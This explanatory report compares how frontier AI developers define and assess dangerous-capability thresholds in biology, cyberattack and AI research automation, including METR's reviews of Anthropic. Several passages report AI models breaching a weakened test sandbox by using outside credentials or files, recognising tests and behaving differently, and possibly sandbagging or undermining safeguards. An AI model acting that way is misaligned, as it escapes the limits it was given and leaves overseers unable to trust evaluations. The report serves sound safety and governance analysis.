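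A risk can be large even if a company can't measure it, and a reader can't tell from a domain profile with no nuclear entry whether testers found nothing or never looked. OpenAI partly makes up for this by training its models to refuse high-risk requests about weapons and testing whether they do. It might also strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts the change because its author considers biology by far the biggest of the four threats. Google still puts all four in one domain, so help with a nuclear weapon could count towards its CBRN level.

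### A biological threshold, part by part

A threshold such as "The model helps people make biological weapons" is too vague to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes what developers add to make such a threshold usable, and compiles six companies' wording as of May 2025.

The first addition is the actor. Skilled people need less help, but there are fewer of them. Anthropic specified people with a basic background in science or engineering, and assumed they had funding and up to a year. Google DeepMind specified a "low-resourced actor", which describes money and equipment more than skill. An unemployed virologist, for example, is low-resourced but skilled.

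Thresholds also differ in the task they cover. Anthropic's covered obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon, so help with one stage could be enough. Amazon's was higher and covered someone who could reliably produce and deploy one. The Forum cautions that information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and dangerous materials. It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, and crossing it does not prove that an attack would succeed.

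The baseline can stay fixed or move with the technology. Suppose that 1% of novices succeed with the tools of 2023, that each new generation of models raises this rate by one percentage point, and that the threshold is an uplift of three points. Against the fixed 2023 baseline, the third generation crosses the threshold. Against a baseline that includes the previous generation, every model has an uplift of one point and none ever crosses it, although 11% of novices would succeed after ten generations. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". It also says that fixed baselines don't account for what people can already get elsewhere, which puts a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals are less strict.

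The threshold also needs to specify how severe the harm must be. Otherwise, a model could cross it by helping to poison one person. Google DeepMind specified a mass casualty event. OpenAI referred to known biological or chemical threats in its threshold and described the resulting harm separately.

Last comes the required uplift, where every company falls back on judgement. The table summarises the threshold for less skilled actors in each framework.

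| Developer | Actor | Task or harm | Baseline | Required help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other public research and tools | "Material" uplift |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Basic science or engineering background | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 | "Significantly" assist |
| Google DeepMind | Low-resourced actor | Cause a mass casualty event | None stated | "Substantial" increase in ability |
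| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Complete complex chemical and biological workflows | Currently available tools | Enough ability to succeed |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled actor | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Currently available tools | "Significantly" lower barriers |
| OpenAI, High | Novice with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |

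The Frontier Model Forum concedes that words such as "significant" leave developers to decide how much uplift matters, and may make it harder to compare organisations. A fully specified threshold might compare two groups of people who have a science degree, no laboratory training, funding and a year to work. The threshold would be met if the group using the model were at least three percentage points more likely to make and release a known pathogen capable of killing a thousand people than the group using the online resources of 2023.

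Two reviewers using this version would no longer disagree about what "significant" means, but they might still lack the evidence to apply it. Even a harmless substitute experiment would need about 420 novices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 1 to 4 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A numerical threshold therefore gains little unless the developer can also run trials of that size.

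### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological capability. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and then deploy them. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that CB-1 covers known weapons and that Anthropic judged the model likely to have crossed it.

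The CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, used to describe a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In version 3.3 of its policy, Anthropic changed this to a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company documents. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording, read literally, sets a higher threshold, because a model could save an expert team months of work without being able to replace its best scientist.

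With only one threshold, every model at least as capable as Mythos Preview would get the same finding. CB-2 separates a model that lets more people use an existing weapon from one that lets a few experts create something worse, for which there may be no vaccine or treatment. The two may also require different protections, because novices are numerous and likely to ask for basic help, while an expert team's questions may look much like ordinary research.

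The two thresholds don't form a simple scale, however, because a model could reach CB-2 without reaching CB-1. A specialised model might help a trained biologist design a new pathogen but be no use to a beginner. Developers also combine these dangers differently. OpenAI rates helping novices with known weapons as High and helping experts with highly dangerous novel ones as Critical, but either can make a model Critical under Microsoft's framework. A model that significantly lowers the barriers for unskilled people to develop and deliver a known weapon could therefore be High at OpenAI and Critical at Microsoft.

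### How much harm "High" means in each domain

OpenAI uses the label "High" in three domains for quite different harms, though the shared word can lead readers to treat the findings as equal. High biological capability makes attacks by non-state groups more likely and more frequent. High cyber capability may upset the balance between attackers and defenders by automating existing attacks and increasing their number. OpenAI describes no direct victims of High capability in AI self-improvement, and treats it as a milestone by which it wants its safety and security investments well under way, before AI research accelerates further.

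The findings share OpenAI's general distinction between existing routes to severe harm (High) and new ones (Critical), so the labels are consistent about novelty. Whether they are also consistent about the amount of harm depends on the severity anchors, which are the minimum number of deaths or amount of damage that counts as severe.

The Frontier Model Forum describes its own anchor only loosely. For comparison, it cites two government anchors, the UK's National Risk Register and a definition from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

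| Anchor | Casualties | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| Frontier Model Forum | "Many people" | Tens of billions of dollars |
| UK National Risk Register, catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
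| FEMA, catastrophic | "Extraordinary levels of mass casualties" | No figure |

In principle, anchors can be used to check the labels against each other. Suppose a model that has just reached High in biology adds one attack every ten years that kills 5,000 people, or 500 expected deaths a year, and a model that has just reached High in cyber adds 100 attacks a year at $50 million each, or $5 billion a year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars as alternatives, which implies very roughly $100 million per casualty. At that rate, the cyber losses equal 50 deaths a year, a tenth of the biological harm. The Frontier Governance Framework's figures of $1 billion and 50 deaths imply $20 million per death, which makes the cyber losses equal to 250 deaths a year, half the biological harm.

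These inputs are invented, and OpenAI didn't propose its anchors as a monetary value for life. But no published figures would allow a proper calculation, so there is no basis for assuming that High means the same amount of harm in each domain.

The anchors don't seem to determine the thresholds either. The dollar anchor in OpenAI's governance framework is at least a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's, yet its Tier 2 bar for biology and cyberattack is nearly the same as the Preparedness Framework's High bar. In biology, a plausible reason is that a novice who can make a dangerous pathogen might kill 50 people or 5,000, so the same ability could matter at either level. This explanation fits cyberattack less well, because a model could plausibly contribute to a billion-dollar incident long before it could automate operations against hardened targets.

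### Gaps and overlaps between domains

Some harms require abilities from more than one domain. Suppose Model D can write convincing messages in a colleague's voice and run known hacking tools, but cannot automate an attack on a well-defended network. It falls below OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion. Someone could still use it to trick an engineer into revealing a password, then have it run the hacking tools from inside the network. Testing the two abilities separately could miss this attack.

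OpenAI covers part of the gap with its research categories. Long-range autonomy includes deceiving people when an attack depends on it. Autonomous replication covers a model that copies itself, acquires resources and causes severe harm through crime, without using any tracked capability. OpenAI tracks neither category because it considered their threat models too immature. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* disputes this, citing a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were already close to replicating autonomously.

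Domains also overlap when one skill is useful in several. Agentic coding, in which a model plans, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps, helps with both breaking into computer systems and building better AI. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the test results that raised the company's concern about Astra showed significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity.

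Risk domains can draw on the same skills, which affects how to read a domain profile. Suppose a new model has a one-in-ten chance of crossing the threshold in cyberattack and the same chance in AI research automation. If the two were independent, learning that the model had crossed the cyberattack threshold would leave the chance for AI research at one in ten. If the same coding skill drove both, the second crossing could be close to certain. A crossing in one domain is therefore a reason to retest the others, and two crossings may reflect a single advance. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges this overlap by including agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding in its assessments as cross-domain abilities.

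Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do when someone tries to bring it out. They fit misaligned behaviour badly because it depends on propensity, which is how often a model does something unprompted. A test that instructs a model to misbehave doesn't show whether it would do so by itself. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model takes an unauthorised action once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of missing it, but the model would still do it about 100 times a day across 100 million daily tasks.

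A cyber level shows that a model can break into a system, but not whether it would do so when nobody wanted it to. This distinction began to matter in practice in 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes growing evidence that models can plan and carry out attacks in pursuit of broader goals, particularly when developers lower the safeguards.

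Developers have begun to consider a model's propensities, or tendencies, but have not defined a scale for them. OpenAI defines two of its research categories, sandbagging (performing differently in a safety test than in real use, whether deliberately or not) and undermining safeguards, as "ability and propensity". Google has a lower-tier threshold for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act undetected and understand its own circumstances. A model that reaches this threshold can still be acceptable if Google judges that it is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm.

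### Dangers that nobody has listed

All of these thresholds cover only dangers that someone has thought of. Collman, Rogero and Brewer consider this a basic flaw. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, but were speaking for themselves. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviews five frameworks, including OpenAI's 2023 beta and the versions that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in early 2025.

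They argue that the risks people can describe are an incomplete and unrepresentative sample of the risks that exist. Capabilities also tend to rise together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may have crossed an unlisted one too, and safeguards for the listed risk may not address the unlisted one. Even for a known harm, there may be no minimum set of abilities to look for. For example, any one of unusual practical knowledge of biology, great skill at learning new tasks, or excellent planning and delegation might be enough to produce an engineered pathogen.

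Collman and colleagues use extreme persuasion as their main example. Anthropic had promised to make a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations represented a substantial amount of risk. It also said it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a risk is no evidence that the risk is small. They want developers to estimate the total risk, including an allowance for what they have missed, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They would accept a rough number if the developer explained and updated it.

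Developers can answer that nobody can design a test for an unspecified danger, and that an estimate of unimagined risks may reflect the estimator's general outlook more than the model. On this view, effort is better spent continuing to look for new dangers and adding them to the framework as they become clear. OpenAI's research categories do this for five capabilities, each with a possible response. Google says it continues to look for further domains, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends using its four features to decide whether a newly discovered risk belongs on the list.

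This reply works for dangers that people recognise but cannot yet measure, but not for those that nobody has imagined, because a research category needs a name. OpenAI's beta framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate concern, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that version 2 replaced this with a plan to revise the framework after a danger becomes known. Anthropic has observed that each major new ability since 2023, such as browsing the web or running code, brought new risks, and it expects the pattern to continue.

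The disagreement matters most for a model that crosses no threshold. A developer could conclude only that the model lacks the listed abilities, and keep some general protections in place. Under its 2026 framework, however, Google treats the risk from a model that reaches none of the levels as acceptable, and can go on developing and releasing it. Google's reason is that such a model shouldn't be able to add much to any serious harm. That reasoning is sound for the scenarios Google has analysed, but the framework applies the conclusion to the whole model, including any risks outside those scenarios.

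## Judging whether a model has reached a threshold

Even when a threshold is precisely worded, someone has to decide whether a model has reached it, and the evidence for that decision differs greatly between domains. In biology, the best evidence would come from experiments with human participants, but these are slow and seldom large enough. In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attack a simulated network and count how far it gets. To judge AI research automation, a developer mostly has to study its own staff and its own rate of progress. A model's domain profile may therefore show it over the threshold in two domains even though the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other.

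### Ruling in, ruling out and precaution

Assessors rule a threshold in by showing that the model has the ability the threshold describes, and rule it out by showing that the model lacks it. Often they can do neither. The developer may then make a precautionary classification, treating the model as over the threshold because the evidence can't rule it out.

Showing that a model lacks a capability is usually harder than showing that it has one. One clean success is enough to show the capability, but a failure may only mean that the model was tested badly. The model may also have failed by chance. A model that fails a task ten times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 26 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty.

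A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic said made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off test environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Some of this improvement could come from the model recognising the test.

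Each mistake has its own cost. A developer that wrongly clears a model releases it without protections it needed, while one that wrongly restricts a model pays for safeguards and turns away legitimate users. Let p be the probability that the model is really over the threshold, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards if it isn't. Precaution has the lower expected cost when

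p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

If H is $980 million and C is $20 million (both figures are invented), a developer should apply the safeguards once p exceeds 2 per cent, without waiting for proof. But C varies between domains. It is higher in cybersecurity, where programmers and network defenders ask every day for the kind of help an attacker would want, than in biology, because most people never ask a chatbot about growing viruses. The same value of p could therefore justify a precaution in biology but not in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber abilities, accepting that its filters would continue to block some harmless requests.

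In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, and classified it as High in biology as a precaution. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes the company as saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model had answered four of ten questions correctly on one hard biology benchmark, where the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5, and had avoided a common error on a test about acquiring pathogens. On other tests it did about as well as o3. Experts saw substantial potential for it to help users, but particularly those who already had laboratory experience, whereas the High threshold concerns novices. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, and OpenAI took one in cybersecurity with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

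If developers can classify models as "High" as a precaution, a reader who sees that label can't tell whether testers demonstrated the ability or couldn't rule it out, unless the developer says which. A precautionary classification can also become permanent, because the developer will find it awkward to place a stronger successor below the threshold and has less reason to pay for a trial that would show whether the model has the ability.

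### Biology and the trial with novices

The most direct test of a threshold about novices is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks either with AI models or with the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

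The measured completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI than without it. But with only nine successes, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly nine points worse with AI to six points better. The hypothetical three-point threshold from the last section lies well inside that range. A trial of this size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised completion from 6.6 per cent to at least about 22 per cent. The result is therefore good evidence against an increase that large, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

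Some secondary results, however, favored the AI group, which had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, whereas the attacker in Anthropic's threat model had up to a year. It tested only laboratory work, not other parts of an attack such as obtaining dangerous materials or releasing a pathogen. The models it tested are now old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026, so developers classify current models mainly from benchmarks and expert opinion. Hong and colleagues' results are a reason to be wary of this approach, because the models of mid-2025 already did well on written biology tests but gave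 novices no clear advantage in the laboratory.

By September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. A randomised trial for CB-2 is hard to imagine because there are too few world-leading specialists to take part and the task would be to develop something that doesn't exist yet. Developers can therefore gather less direct evidence about CB-2 than about CB-1, even though CB-2 is the more dangerous biological threshold.

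### Cyberattack and the simulated network

Cybersecurity is easier to test realistically, because a simulated computer network is still a computer network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the institute in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts.

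Three successes in ten attempts show that a model can take over this network, but ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate well. Three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent, so the apparent doubling between April and May could be chance.

Small changes in skill also make a large difference to how often a model completes a long attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 90 per cent of them would complete the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time (0.9³²). A success rate of 96.3 per cent per step would raise that to 30 per cent, and 98.4 per cent would raise it to 60 per cent. A developer that counts only completed attacks could therefore see no progress for several generations of models, then find that a new model has suddenly crossed the threshold. The average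 number of steps completed gives earlier warning, which matters for a model like Model A that is just below the cyber threshold.

The main limit is that the network had no human defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results show that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network if somebody gave it a way in. OpenAI's High threshold concerns hardened targets, so applying the results to it takes judgement.

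Benchmarks of separate skills offer much larger samples. Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security. With so many test items, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. However, finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and a model may have read about published flaws during training. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. This is better evidence that Mythos 5.2 can find new flaws, but outsiders can't check it.

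Better evidence doesn't always produce a clearer classification. In its summary of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports findings relative to its chemical and biological thresholds. On cyber, it says only that the model has the strongest overall abilities of any it has released, which compares the model with earlier ones but doesn't place it above or below a threshold.

### A threshold for the pace of AI research

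In February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. One difficulty with this threshold is that it required full automation of an entry-level researcher's work. A model might do nine-tenths of the tasks and fail at the rest, and people can reasonably disagree about how much the rest matters.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold that would be met if AI compressed two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic later conceded that this could be read as doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. It specified the first meaning in version 3.1, in April.

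The choice of reading affects when a threshold is judged to be crossed. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were working at about 12 times their unassisted productivity, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An assessor who applied the productivity reading literally would have declared the threshold crossed long before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

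Even if an answer of 12 is truthful, progress could be less than twice as fast. Suppose a project spends half its time on coding and analysis and half waiting for training runs. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the project takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.85 times.

Anthropic has since revised the policy again, and the version in force since July 2026 gives two ways to reach the threshold, as Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article on Anthropic's filings. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of improvement across its models. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part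 of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Whether a model meets the test of pace for AI research depends partly on the organisation using it. If Anthropic licensed identical weights to a company with a tenth of its chips and no research staff, progress there would not double, so the model would not reach the threshold there. A biological finding applies to the model wherever it runs, though the same system card may report both kinds of finding.

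### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Most of the evidence about pace is private. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied on internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such surveys unreliably. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

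In its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed AI had been key to keeping the faster trend going.

In September the company introduced another measure, the R&D Automation Index. It grades AI's role in each area of the company's research from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At AL4 the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. No measured area had reached AL5. The index tracks automation better than a poll does, but it doesn't measure how fast research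 progresses. If the work that Claude doesn't lead includes the slowest steps, the pace of progress could stay well below double. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to grade AI's own contribution could also introduce errors.

### METR's two reports of November 2026

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for its next assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It published two reports on 5 November.

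METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The threshold figure of 2 lies inside the interval, so this statistic alone doesn't establish whether the threshold has been reached. METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, with a wider plausible range of 1.3 to 3. It warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. It also thought that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 12.5 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would be an acceleration of only 1.5. The normal rate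 matters for the classification because one baseline in Anthropic's policy is the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without significant help from AI.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and very roughly attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That would still satisfy Anthropic's wording, which requires AI to explain a substantial part of a doubling, but not necessarily all of it.

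The estimate also depended on which models the evaluators counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz lists successive estimates of at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card, about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card, and 1.9 from METR once it had included unreleased models. He argues that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed. On this question, outsiders with only public data may classify a model differently from insiders, even if both reason well.

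METR's second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. METR calculated from the private version of the August report that the acceleration was then 1.97. The published phrase, "less than a factor of 2", was accurate but did not show how close the figure was to 2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

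Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further, concluding from METR's published assessment and the text of Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted material. Her conclusion does not strictly contradict the researchers' July view, because she was judging later evidence. But the range of opinion among well-informed people shows how much room for interpretation the wording leaves, even though it includes a number.

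Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement from the published evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason has some force, because publishing the causes of an acceleration might spread it, but the public must still rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for such work, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it free access to models.

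Even within the August Risk Report, outside reviewers examined some parts more closely than others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also writing for METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, so readers can see the full review. They can see only part of the deeper check on AI research.

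### What Anthropic declared

Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The table is based on Zinner's quotations from the documents.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might notice a significant acceleration only after the event |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, had failed to notice an acceleration in time before, and had designated no current model as over the threshold |
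| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications and promised further reports, so "activated" suggests more than the company had declared in the filing.

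The system card and the filing can both be right, because the card covers a single released model and the filing covers the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was not persuaded and accused Anthropic of gaslighting readers about the AI research threshold. Someone who read only the card would have got the wrong impression of where the company stood a day later.

Anthropic concluded from a forecast that the threshold was met. A precautionary classification, in the strict sense, would have said only that Anthropic could not rule the threshold out. The word "expect" in its policy allows it to rely on a forecast, for good reason. Benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, and Anthropic had already admitted to recognising one acceleration too late. If it waited for a clear trend, it would put safeguards in place only after the models that needed them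 had arrived.

However, a classification based on a forecast is harder to check than one based on a test. Anyone with access to Mythos Preview and a suitable network can repeat the UK institute's experiment. By contrast, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner points out that METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

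## Combining domain results into one level

Once assessors have a finding for every domain, the developer can publish the findings as a list or combine them into one level. Combining them requires a rule, and two reasonable rules can give different results for which of two models is more dangerous. Developers rarely state which rule they use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safety frameworks mostly judge separately whether each risk is acceptable, and often omit or only imply how to judge all the risks together. They find it especially unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

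### Four rules and three models

Suppose a developer rates a model from 0 to 3 in each domain. A 0 means no worrying ability, 1 means early signs, 2 means the model has crossed the capability threshold, and 3 means it has crossed a second, higher threshold. Three invented models have the following ratings for biology, cyberattack and AI research automation, in that order: Model E has (3, 0, 0), Model F has (1, 1, 2) and Model G has (2, 2, 2).

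The table applies four rules to the invented domain results. The weights in the weighted sum are also invented, and reflect the view of a developer that considers biology the most serious domain.

| Rule | Calculation | Model E | Model F | Model G | Most dangerous first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-domain rule | Largest of the three findings | 3 | 2 | 2 | E, then F and G tied |
| Average | Sum of the findings, divided by three | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 | G, F, E |
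| Weighted sum | 0.5 × biology + 0.3 × cyberattack + 0.2 × AI research | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | G, E, F |
| Count of crossed thresholds | Number of findings of 2 or more | 1 | 1 | 3 | G, then E and F tied |

The findings are the same throughout, yet no two rules put the models in the same order.

With an average or a weighted sum, a low finding in one domain can offset a high one in another. Model E's average of 1.0 is the same as that of a model with early signs in every domain and nothing worse. There is little reason to allow this offset, because Model E's inability to hack doesn't make its help with a pathogen any less dangerous. Risk managers do sometimes accept similar trade-offs. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if its owner has achieved an equal or greater reduction somewhere else. But that principle applies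 to real reductions in risk, not to low findings in other domains.

Counting crossed thresholds prevents a low result in one domain from offsetting a high result in another, but the count for Model E is the same whether it has barely crossed the biological threshold or far exceeded it. Counting also overstates the change in Model G if a single advance in coding caused it to cross two of its three thresholds.

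### Nineteen profiles with the same level

The highest-domain rule is the simplest of the four and the most cautious about a single bad finding, but it discards the most detail about the rest of the profile. Take three domains with three possible findings in each, such as below High, High and Critical. Of the 27 possible domain profiles, one gets the lowest overall level (below High everywhere), seven get the middle level, and 19 get the top level. In general, with n possible findings and k domains, the share of profiles at the top is

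1 − ((n − 1) / n)^k.

Adding domains makes the crowding worse. With five domains, 211 of 243 profiles (87 per cent) get the top level.

These figures count possible profiles and don't predict how many real models will reach the top level. Nineteen models in 27 would reach it only if every profile were equally likely. If each of three domains had a 10 per cent chance of a top finding, independently of the others, 27 per cent of models would get the top level. Even if the profiles aren't equally likely, a reader who knows only that a model is at the top level can't tell which of the 19 profiles it has.

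A developer can easily recover some of the lost detail by naming the domain that set the overall level. The label "Critical, because of biology" leaves nine possible profiles. Adding "alone" reduces that to four, because no other domain can then be Critical.

### Averaging ranks

Model F has a higher average than Model E, 1.33 to 1.0, but only because the developer numbered its levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Those numbers rank the levels without measuring how far apart they are. If the developer considers the top level much worse than the one below it and assigns it 10, Model E's average rises to 3.33 while Model F's stays at 1.33. The averages are equal when the top level is assigned 4, and any higher value puts Model E first.

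An average of ranks is therefore meaningful only if each step up the scale adds the same amount of danger in every domain, which no framework described so far claims. The highest-domain rule and the count don't require equal steps, because renumbering the levels without changing their order never changes which finding is highest or whether it crosses a threshold. Both rules still assume that a given level is about equally serious in each domain, which may not be true of OpenAI's "High".

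Weights can correct for differences between domains, but someone has to choose them, and the choice can change which model rates as worse. In the invented comparison of OpenAI's High thresholds, cyberattack did either a tenth or half as much harm as biology, depending on the severity anchor. Suppose a developer used these ratios as weights to compare two models, one that scores 1 in biology and 0 elsewhere, and another that scores 3 in cyberattack and 0 elsewhere. Weights of 10 to 1 give totals of 10 and 3, so the first model rates as worse, while weights of 2 to 1 give totals of 2 and 3, so the second does.

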